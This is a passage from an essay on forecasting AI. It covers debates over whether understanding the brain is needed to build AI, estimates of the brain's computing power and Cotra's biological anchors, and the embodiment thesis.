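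Myers illustrated this with the protein RHEB, a chain of 184 amino acids. By his reckoning, Kurzweil's compression would leave about 12 bytes for it. But nobody could tell from those bytes what RHEB does. Biologists had to discover by experiment that it helps control cell growth through its effects on other proteins, and they would have to do the same for every other protein involved in building a brain. Myers added that scientists hadn't even learned to predict a protein's folded shape.

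Myers predicted that by 2020 no computer would take an unknown protein sequence and derive a complete description of its functions. He was right, although that year DeepMind's AlphaFold became able to predict the shapes of many proteins accurately. A protein's shape is only part of what he asked for. But AlphaFold also complicates the view that understanding comes first, because it learned from known protein structures, without a complete theory of how proteins fold.

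Kurzweil replied that Myers had misread him. He had said two decades, not one, and had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He had argued that the genome limits how much information a brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. He also pointed to repetition in the brain. The cerebellum, which helps with skilled movement, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and he thought the cortex repeated a more complicated module about a billion times.

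Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, answered that the size of a seed doesn't limit the complexity of what grows from it if later processes add information. Myers drew a comparison with computers, where counting the transistors in an Intel processor doesn't reveal how much code is in Microsoft Word, and a perfect emulator of the chip doesn't include the game *Halo: Reach*. A gamer can buy the game separately, but nobody can buy a copy of the human operating system. Myers also complained that Kurzweil had given no measure of how much scientists already knew about the brain, so "exponential" progress could mean anything.

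The neurologist Steven Novella mostly sided with Myers in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He argued that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. For example, the visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, and language areas need exposure to language. But he thought Myers was too harsh, because some technologies, such as genome sequencing, had improved exponentially. He said speech recognition had not, because each small gain in accuracy seemed much harder than the last. Neural networks greatly improved it within a few years.

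Kurzweil and Myers were partly talking about different things. In information theory, an object is simple if a short program can generate it, however complicated it looks. A few lines of code can print the digits of pi forever. If cells follow fixed rules, their interactions add no information in this sense, even when the result is hard to understand. Chance events and experience do add information, which is why Kurzweil limited his claim to the brain before it has any experience. On that narrow point his reasoning was sound, though it did not count the information needed to specify the cell's machinery.

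But the calculation did not support any date, because a short program can still be very hard to find. The number of possible files of 25 million bytes has about 60 million digits, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce one that builds a brain. Myers was therefore right that getting from a genome to a brain is difficult.

### The design and what it learns

Separating the information needed to build a learning system from the information the system later acquires makes the dispute clearer. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) compared the genome's capacity with the information needed to specify the brain's wiring. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying the neuron each connection leads to takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a full list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome holds about 6 ×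 10⁹ bits, which makes it roughly 600,000 times too small to store that list.

Zador called this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck". The worm *C. elegans* does not have this problem, because its genome has ample room to list every connection. A mammal's genome has to contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a full list. Such rules can be very short. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size.

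A mammal does not have to learn everything the genome leaves out, because some of the wiring is accidental and many different arrangements would work equally well. Zador himself concluded that most animal behaviour is innate. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. In his view, evolution has compressed useful behaviour into wiring rules, and animals learn quickly because so much is already built in.

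He and his colleagues later tested whether a short set of rules could carry a skill. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), they used a small network as an artificial genome. It generated all the weights of a larger network by taking the labels of two neurons at a time and producing the strength of the connection between them. In each round, the larger network trained on its task for a while, the small one learned to approximate the resulting weights, and the larger one started the next round from that approximation.

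A genome of about 2,000 numbers generated a network of about 600,000 numbers for recognising handwritten digits. That network was right 94% of the time before any further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. A network compressed 92-fold classified colour photographs of ten kinds of object with 76% accuracy, compared with 89% after full training. So a short description can encode a lot of ability in a simple task. But a mammal's genome would need far greater compression, and the method did not help when the researchers moved from digits to pictures of clothes.

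Language models similarly combine a short design, written by developers, with a large amount of detail learned in training. nanoGPT, a teaching program by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, defines a model like OpenAI's GPT-2 in about 300 lines of code and trains it with about 300 more. The largest of Meta's Llama 3 models has 405 billion learned weights, which take up about 810 billion bytes at two bytes each. That is more than 30,000 times Kurzweil's estimate of the size of the brain's design.

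This partly supports Kurzweil, since a learning system can need far fewer than a million lines of code. It also supports Myers on one point, because those 600 lines are useless without a large library of other software, much as a genome is useless without a cell. The comparison with an Intel chip leaves out machines that could acquire their own software. Nobody could buy the human operating system, but people had put much of what they know on the internet, where a machine could learn from it.

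In a discussion recorded by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2023), Demis Hassabis compared the internet to coal and oil. He said the Industrial Revolution would have been much harder if people had had to go straight to nuclear or solar power. AI developers similarly found a huge store of human knowledge on the internet, already there to use.

In 2019 Zador wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense, and that scaling alone seemed unlikely to help. He thought that only a machine built on the brain's design principles could do what people do, and compared other machines to an aeroplane, which flies faster than a bird but cannot dive into water to catch a fish. Larger models trained on more data later learned to do much of the language and reasoning he had said networks lacked.

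### Borrowing from the brain

Some people who thought the brain was relevant to building AI had never thought they needed to understand all of it. In March 2010 Shane Legg gave a talk at Oxford called *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* According to the abstract, much about the brain was still a mystery, but Legg thought that what scientists did know offered useful design ideas for AGI.

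Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg that year, set out a similar plan in an interview for The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010). He wanted to know what algorithms the brain uses, and did not care about the details of its cells and chemicals. Silicon has different constraints, so the best way to run an algorithm on a computer might be nothing like the brain's way. He thought detailed brain simulation was at least 50 years away from producing AGI. He saw getting from perception to concepts as the hard problem, since no learning algorithm could form an abstract idea such as "city" from sensory data.

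This position has held up better than either Kurzweil's or his critics'. Neuroscience contributed several ideas to deep learning, and the CBMM panel, which included Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, discussed some of them. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks with a background in psychology, thought the largest contribution was the idea that a big network of simple units could do complicated things just by changing the strengths of its connections. This isn't obvious, and people explored it because brains seem to work that way.

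Other contributions were smaller. Real neurons sometimes fail to fire when they should, and this helped inspire dropout, which switches off random units during training so that a network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Two colleagues also told Hinton that the smooth S-shaped curve then used for artificial neurons was a poor model of real ones. A simpler function, which outputs zero for any negative input and leaves positive inputs unchanged, was more realistic and also worked better. Hassabis mentioned memory replay, in which a system trains again on stored experiences. Zador's examples were convolutional networks, which process images in a way partly inspired by the visual cortex, and reinforcement learning, which owes a lot to studies of animals.

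Engineers could take these ideas without a theory of the whole brain. Sutskever said that borrowing them successfully takes "incredible taste", because neuroscience has produced an enormous number of facts and it is hard to tell which ones matter. Some of the most important parts of modern AI came from outside neuroscience, such as the transformer, which came from work on machine translation.

Hassabis said in 2023 that language models had surprised him too. Five years earlier, he would have expected a machine to need a body or a simulated world to form abstract concepts but, he said, "it just turns out, there is this other way to do it". He thought AI could still take ideas about memory and planning from neuroscience, though the field's influence on AI had perhaps peaked.

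A survey Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, just before deep learning became dominant, shows how uncertain experts were about what would work. They asked four groups which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The groups were participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of a Greek AI association, and 100 of the most cited AI authors. Respondents could choose any number of approaches, and 170 of the 549 people invited replied.

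| Approach | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Architectures that combine several mental abilities | 42.0% |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| Methods nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |

Between 35% and 40% of respondents chose each of neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, the combination that later worked best. More chose cognitive science. The three most popular approaches all involve learning how minds work and then building something similar, so the critics' assumption was also popular among AI specialists. Opinions varied most on emulation, which was chosen by 46% of the AGI group and none of the most cited authors.

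The survey can't show much more than that. Fewer than a third of those invited answered, and the largest group of respondents had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom ran or hosted. Müller and Bostrom also said they had compiled the list of options from many sources without attaching much importance to it. Respondents' choices had no clear relationship with the dates they forecast. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of such a machine by 2040.

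### Why Hofstadter and Hinton changed their minds

Douglas Hofstadter doubted the short timescales at the 2006 Summit, and in 2023 he explained why to the podcast host Kim in *Doug Hofstadter*. He had learned to program as a teenager, when one typing error could ruin a program. To him, AI meant trying to make very rigid machines behave fluidly. He thought this was possible in principle, but expected it to take hundreds of years for a machine to come anywhere near the human mind.

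Hofstadter's confidence weakened as computers beat champions at chess and Go, and then learned to translate and answer difficult questions. He was most surprised that signals in a large language model travel in only one direction. He had written two books arguing that a self arises from loops in which a system represents itself, and he would not have expected deep thought from a network without them. He may have given up more of his theory than he had to, because although signals travel one way while a model works out each word, the model then takes that word as part of its next input, which forms a kind of loop.

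Hofstadter concluded that the human mind might be less mysterious and less complex than he had believed. He found this depressing and the speed of change terrifying. He still called it "a deep mistake" to treat systems that have experienced nothing but text as reliable authorities on the world (The Decoder, 2023).

Hinton's change of mind went further, because he stopped treating the brain as the standard. He told the CBMM audience that for 50 years he had thought making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better. Shortly after he left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, he said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023) that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people.

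The change came in the spring of 2023, while he was thinking about computers that would use less energy by working more like brains. Comparing the two designs, he noticed an advantage of digital machines. Thousands of copies of a model can run on different computers with exactly the same weights. Each copy can learn from different data, and the copies can then combine their weight changes, so that each gains what the others learned. A person who knows quantum mechanics has to teach it to someone else slowly, in words.

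Hinton's other reason was that the models seemed to store knowledge more efficiently than the brain does. Brown reports Hinton's estimate in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that they have far fewer connections than a human brain but know a thousand times as much. The models learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error, and Hinton suspected that this method was better than whatever the brain uses. He thought evolution could not have produced such machines, because they need too much energy.

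The point about copies is solid, since it follows from how computers work. The thousandfold figure is only an impression, and it counts facts that a model can state but leaves out what people know about moving and handling things. Models also read vastly more than any child hears. Hinton replied that critics were comparing an educated student with a network that started from nothing. He argued that a trained language model can learn a new task from a few examples almost as a student can, because both already know a lot.

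If Hinton is right, a machine could overtake people by working differently from the brain, so the gaps in our understanding of the brain are very weak evidence about how far away powerful AI is. Neither his argument nor Hofstadter's surprise depends on how large the danger is. Together they are evidence that two people who had thought about minds for decades had misjudged how hard it would be to build intelligence.

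### AI in late 2026

By 2026 AI systems were doing research mathematics. That summer an internal OpenAI model solved ten significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, as Aaronson noted with some weariness in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI chose problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade and spent less than $2,000 on each solution. One problem was to determine how players' chances of winning a quantum game change when they must play many copies of it at once. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) recalled spending a couple of years on this problem as a graduate student.

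The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and a collaborator used Anthropic's language models to prove that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can reach an infinite value in finite time. Scientific American reported that a computer had checked the proof. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Aaronson (October 2026) described in "The Mathocalypse". The result implies that for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can find even slightly better approximations than the standard ones, unless a very widely held belief about computation is wrong.

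Aaronson was once a sceptic himself. In an older post, *The Singularity Is Far*, which has almost the same title as Linden's essay, he allowed that people might have superintelligent AI in a century, but thought it less likely than enthusiasts supposed. Since then, nobody has discovered how a mathematician's brain finds a proof.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof and developers can discard failed attempts. Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it spent the money on without finding a solution. In most other work, wrong answers are harder to spot. Unreliability has been one of the psychologist Gary Marcus's main complaints for years. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he also argued that neural networks need too much data, transfer poorly to unfamiliar situations, and have trouble distinguishing causes from correlations.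 He has since stressed that language models lack a stable, explicit model of the world, which he thinks is why they state falsehoods so fluently. New proofs of old conjectures are hard to reconcile with his doubts about open-ended reasoning, but they don't show that the models are reliable.

Some of the people building AI also point to gaps in it. Hassabis has listed continual learning, long-term reasoning and parts of memory as unsolved, though he also told an audience in June 2026 that people would look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity", according to the transcript published by Stanford Graduate School of Business.

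Neuroscience may still have something to offer AI. Hinton thinks that AI has yet to make proper use of fast weights, which are connections that change quickly and temporarily in response to what has just happened, as some synapses do. He described hardware as the obstacle, because today's chips are efficient only when they can apply the same weights to many inputs at once, and fast weights would differ for each input.

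## Can the brain's computing power be used to forecast AI?

Even engineers who don't need to understand how the brain works can use it to estimate how much computing power AI needs. The brain is the only known system that can do everything a person does, so an equally powerful computer should in principle be able to do the same. A forecaster who works out the brain's computing power could then estimate when such a computer will become affordable. Several well-known forecasts of AI began this way.

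### Scaling up from the eye

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, knew from experience how much computing a robot needs to see. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he used this knowledge to estimate the computing power of the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the rest of the brain, and Moravec assumed that each one reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or 10⁹, instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

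Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, or a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check, because Moravec gave no independent reason for choosing a thirtieth.

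His total works out to only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate one. He was estimating what an efficient program would need to do the same job as a group of about a thousand neurons, not what it would take to emulate them.

Moravec expected a machine this powerful to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s, but he expected human-level AI to take longer. In *Rise of the Robots*, he wrote that robots with this much computing power would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

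Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, counted connections instead. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In *SingularityisNear Appendix* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he rounded this to 10¹⁶ and predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023, and the power of ten billion brains by around 2049. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, his date of 2045 for the Singularity came largely from extrapolating hardware and guessing how much machine computing it would take to transform society. In Edge's *THE SINGULARITY*, Kurzweil acknowledged that many observers accepted his forecast for hardware but that the software was more controversial.

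Moravec's hardware forecast proved very accurate. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5090, a graphics card that can do about 10¹⁴ ordinary arithmetic operations a second, for $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money. Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 was more than 100 times too high, although chips do better on the less precise arithmetic that AI mostly uses. In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he lowered his estimate for the brain to 10¹⁴.

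### Carlsmith's four methods

Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk now called Coefficient Giving, made the most thorough attempt to answer this question. It wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive so that it could decide what to fund. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a human brain can do. The report was prompted by arguments from Dario Amodei, who had trained in the physics of neural circuits and was then advising Open Philanthropy, but Carlsmith cautioned that its conclusions were not necessarily Amodei's.

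Carlsmith, whose background was in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts about a premise of the AI forecasts. He listed 25 of them under neuroscience, including Eve Marder, Konrad Kording, Anthony Zador and Anders Sandberg. That is nearly twice the number of brain and cognitive scientists who spoke at the seven Singularity Summits combined. Carlsmith warned that the experts were not a representative sample. He had found them partly through other experts and professional connections, which he thought probably favoured people sympathetic to low figures.

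In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he compared the task to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you can study is made of steel. You might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough to do what the steel does, but you would not learn the smallest number that could span the river. In the same way, studying the brain can show that some amount of computing is sufficient, but a more efficient program might need much less.

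His main method was to estimate the cost of modelling the spikes that neurons send one another across synapses. The simplest version of the estimate multiplies three numbers:

- The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
- Each synapse receives a spike 0.1 to 1 times a second, on average.
- A computer needs 1 to 100 operations to work out the effect of each spike.

Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁷. One operation per spike is enough if all that matters is how much the spike raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage, because the computer only has to add two numbers. The higher figure allows for complications, including learning.

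On average, neurons fire much less often than Kurzweil's 200 times a second. They can fire more than 100 times a second in bursts, but spikes use too much energy for neurons to sustain that rate. One study that Carlsmith relied on calculated that cortical neurons averaging just 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents flowing in and out of a neuron, takes about a million operations to simulate one second of a single neuron's activity. For 100 billion neurons, that again comes to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought the model was more detailed than necessary.

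Another method extends Moravec's approach by taking a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scaling up the computing power required to the whole brain. Carlsmith pointed out that the retina does more than detect edges and motion. For example, it can anticipate where a moving object is going and signal that an expected flash did not arrive. Recent neural networks that predict the retina's output would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up this estimate gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain.

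Image recognition gives a lower estimate. A network that names the main object in a photograph about as well as a person needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to handle ten images a second. The first area of the cortex that processes vision has roughly 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons. Dividing the network's FLOP/s by that share gives less than 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain, but that area does many things besides naming objects. Carlsmith gave both results less weight than his main method.

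Carlsmith's remaining methods do not depend on knowing what neurons do. One uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If a computer needs no more than one operation for each bit the brain erases, this is also an upper limit on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. The last method compares how fast signals move around in brains and in computers. AI Impacts made a similar comparison and estimated 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but Carlsmith had not checked that estimate closely.

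He concluded that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s was a plausible range and that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough. He put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%. He also stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that running a mind on such a computer would require the right software.

### Could a single neuron be a computer in itself?

The most serious objection from neuroscience concerns dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives most of its signals. Simple models treat dendrites as wires that carry inputs to the cell body, which adds them up and fires if the total is high enough. Real dendrites can also fire spikes, and inputs that arrive close together on one branch can have a bigger effect than the same inputs spread out. In one study of living rats, dendrites fired five to ten times as often as cell bodies.

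In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues tried to measure how much this adds by training artificial neural networks to predict the output of a very detailed model of one neuron from the cortex. They needed a seven-layer network, which Carlsmith calculated would take about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to run. For 100 billion neurons, that makes 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, more than he had thought likely to be needed. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor from the neuron model, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough.

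Carlsmith took this result seriously but did not think it settled the matter. A smaller network might do the same job, as Beniaguev and colleagues acknowledged, and the brain may not depend on the exact timing of every spike. Also, predicting a system can take far more computing than the system itself performs, as when meteorologists use supercomputers to predict hurricanes.

Amodei suggested a more general reply, based on the shape of dendrites. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 operations and deciding whether to fire takes perhaps 10 more, or 1,010 in total. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, and each branch adds up its 100 inputs and makes its own decision before passing the result on, the total rises only to 1,120. Because branches form a tree, the number of extra decisions can't exceed the number of inputs.

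This reply works well if the computer updates every synapse at every moment. But Carlsmith's low figures depend on processing a synapse only when a spike arrives, which is rare. If the computer has to recalculate hundreds of dendritic branches every millisecond, even when no spike has arrived, dendrites could multiply the computing power required by 100 or more. If it has to update the synapses every millisecond, even the simplest possible model needs 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

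Neurons also communicate through chemicals that spread more widely than those at a synapse. Neuropeptides, for instance, drift through the fluid between cells and can change how whole groups of neurons behave. They clearly matter to what the brain does, but Carlsmith was asking whether modelling them would take much more computation. A neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet of a neuropeptide, and the effects can last for minutes, so a computer could update them much less often than spikes. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Marder, who studies how such chemicals alter neural circuits, cautioned that slow and fast processes in the brain interact, and that neuroscientists separate them partly for convenience.

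In a 2015 blog post, the machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated that the brain performs at least 10²¹ FLOP/s, far more than Moravec or Kurzweil had estimated, and concluded that a technological singularity this century was unlikely. To get this figure, he multiplied 86 billion neurons by 200 updates a second, 10,000 synapses per neuron and 250 dendrite branches per neuron, then by 5 for the lingering effects of recent activity in synapses and by 5 again for those in dendrite branches.

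The weak point is multiplying the synapses by the branches, which counts a separate calculation for every possible pair even though each synapse sits on only one branch. A computer could work out what happens at each synapse and then combine the results branch by branch, adding 10,000 and 250 instead of multiplying them. That cuts the total by a factor of about 240. If the computer also keeps a running record of each neuron's state, it doesn't need to go back over recent activity, which removes another factor of 25. The result is about 2 × 10¹⁷, close to the top of Carlsmith's range. Dettmers thought his original figure was too low because it left out processes such as changes in gene activity. But the complexity of a cell's processes doesn't show that a computer has to copy them to think as well as a brain.

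### Cotra turned brain figures into training costs

Moravec and Kurzweil mostly compared the brain with the computer that would *run* an AI. Developers first have to train the AI, which takes far more computing. Carlsmith's example was a network that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one image but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Moravec had foreseen something like this in 1998, when he imagined factories where big computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, would learn from large sets of examples and then copy the results into many robots.

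Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used his figures to estimate how much computation training would take. In a draft report she shared in September 2020, she tried to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used several "biological anchors", each of which gives a total number of operations, or FLOP, for training.

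The simplest anchor is a human lifetime. A brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. If a machine could learn as efficiently as a person, this would be enough to train it. But a child starts with a brain that evolution has shaped, so at the other extreme Cotra used the computing done by every animal's nervous system since neurons first evolved, which she estimated at about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

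She gave most weight to anchors between the two. These assume that a transformative model will need somewhat more computing power than a brain when it runs, and use the behaviour of real neural networks to estimate how much data a model of that size needs. The amount of computation needed for training depends heavily on how long the model must run before its performance can be scored. If a model runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and needs 10¹⁵ examples, training takes 10³¹ FLOP when each example lasts a second, as in predicting the next word. It takes nearly 10³⁶ FLOP when each example lasts a day, as it might for some kinds of work.

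Cotra then estimated when somebody could afford this. She assumed that computing would get cheaper, that better algorithms would reduce the amount required, and that companies would spend more on their largest training runs. Her median estimate was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

This framework is better than Moravec's because it tries to estimate the cost of the software as well as the hardware. But its forecasts still depend heavily on the initial estimate of the brain's computing power, and Carlsmith's plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of 10,000. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, as Cotra roughly assumed, it would take about 33 years to fall by that factor.

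### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021 Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He wrote much of it as imagined conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He pointed out that in 1988 Moravec had used the same kind of reasoning to forecast human-level AI around 2010.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that a machine would not use computing in the way a brain does. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought the number of operations the brain performs is just as uninformative, because the amount of computing an AI needs depends on what its designers know. They might need a vast amount with poor methods but far less than any anchor suggests with better ones, and nobody can use chip prices to predict when those better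 methods will be discovered. Estimates of how much computing evolution used have the same problem, since engineers don't search for good designs as blindly as natural selection does.

Cotra had allowed for better algorithms, but she treated their improvement as a steady trend. Yudkowsky expected new ideas to change how developers used computers, as deep learning had. He declined to give a date, though he suspected that powerful AI would arrive before her median date.

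Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were more useful as a loose upper bound than as a prediction of the year AI would be built. This is a reasonable defence, because if a certain amount of computing is enough to build AI by known methods, discovering a better method can only bring the date forward. But the bound depends on known methods working at that scale, which was part of the dispute.

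The history of computers supports Yudkowsky on timing. IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008. If Carlsmith's best guess is right, that was enough computing power to match a human brain, but for many years afterward nobody knew how to program a computer to do what a brain can do.

### How do recent models compare?

AI companies rarely publish how much computing their best models need, so most figures for 2025 and 2026 are estimates. Open models are easier to check. A common rule is that training takes about six operations (FLOP) per weight for each token of text. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, uses 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by this rule. The research group Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, a much larger effort by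 Elon Musk's company xAI.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which filled many new data centres in 2025 and 2026, can each do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers often use for training. If 100,000 of them ran for 100 days at 40% of full speed, they would perform about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which gives some idea of what was possible in 2026.

| What the figure describes | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
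| Cotra's human lifetime anchor | 10²⁴ |
| Training Kimi K2 (2025) | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Training Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 100 days on 100,000 Blackwell chips | 7 × 10²⁶ |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ |

The largest training runs have therefore used several hundred times as much computation as the lifetime anchor, but far less than the evolution anchor. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only about 5% of the weight in her forecast. AI systems that can do research mathematics are good evidence that developers did not need anything close to evolution's total computation to get this far. They also suggest that the larger of her middle anchors are too high, at least for mathematics and programming.

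We can't conclude that the lifetime anchor was right. Carlsmith's full range, rather than his best guess, puts a human lifetime anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. Language models also learn from far more text than a child hears, so a similar total may be a coincidence. Algorithms have improved since 2020, so a developer using that year's methods would have needed far more computing to train an equally good model. Cotra was also forecasting an effect on the world, which is harder than a score on a mathematics problem to compare with a number of operations.

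Running a language model takes relatively little arithmetic. Generating each token takes about two operations per weight in use, so Kimi K2 needs roughly 6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. At 50 tokens a second, much faster than anybody talks, it uses about 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is below the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. The computer also needs enough memory to hold all trillion weights, which this figure doesn't count.

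This suggests that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is ample for much writing and programming. The evidence is weaker for the brain as a whole, because Kimi K2 works only with text. Carlsmith noted that about 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and that people born without a cerebellum can have serious trouble controlling their movements even when their intelligence is only mildly affected.

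## Does intelligence need a body?

Language models such as Kimi K2 write and program well although they have no body and learned mostly from text. Many philosophers, roboticists and psychologists had expected this to be impossible because they held the embodiment thesis, the claim that intelligence depends on a body that senses and acts in the world. If they were right, a program on a server would never become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

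Defenders of the view that intelligence needs a body have made three distinct claims. The first is that a mind becomes intelligent only by growing up in a world it can move through and handle. The second is that words have no meaning for anything that has never seen, touched or tasted what they refer to. The third is that a system without a body can't do much harm. Each could be true without the others. A machine without a body might learn to reason and still have a strange idea of what a lemon is, and it might be able to steal money from a bank account with or without a better one.

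### Dreyfus and Brooks

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that intelligence needs a body to develop in his 1967 paper "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent". AI programs of the time manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. Dreyfus objected that people seldom deal with the world this way. An experienced driver changes gear without consulting a rule, and someone who walks into a room notices what matters without going through everything that doesn't. A programmer who tried to write down what is relevant would need rules for when each rule applies, then rules for when those apply, and so on. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because their bodies have skills and needs that make some things stand out from the start.

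In the 1992 edition of *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus considered neural networks, which don't need anyone to write the rules. He thought a network would still generalise in ways people found bizarre unless it had a humanlike body and shared human needs and emotions.

Douglas Lenat, who was trying to give a computer common sense by having people enter millions of facts, challenged Dreyfus's claim that intelligence needs a body by pointing to a patient described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. Madeleine was blind from birth and had never been able to use her hands, but she had learned a great deal from books that other people read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings and a body that could move around in the world. That may be so, but if such limited contact with the world is enough, intelligence depends much less on eyes, hands and skilled movement than his thesis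 seemed to imply.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reached a similar view by building machines. Most mobile robots of the early 1980s made a detailed internal map before they moved. In *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*, he recalled that they would sense, compute for 15 minutes on a mainframe, move a couple of feet and start again. His first robot had a tiny onboard processor and reacted directly to what it sensed. On the day his team switched it on, it wandered about without hitting anything and avoided people who walked up to it.

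In a 1991 paper, "Intelligence without Representation", Brooks supported his approach with the history of life. Single-celled organisms appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, but people have been writing for only about 5,000 years. Since sensing and moving took nearly all of that time to evolve, Brooks inferred that they must be the hard part, and that reasoning and language are fairly simple once a creature can move around and react. He advised researchers to build simple robots first and then gradually more capable ones.

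Hans Moravec had drawn a different lesson from the same history. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he noted that computers could already play board games as well as adults but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. If sensing and moving are the hard part, a machine might well learn to reason before it can clear a table. The evolutionary history is evidence of which abilities are difficult, but Brooks needed a further premise to show that the difficult ones have to come first.

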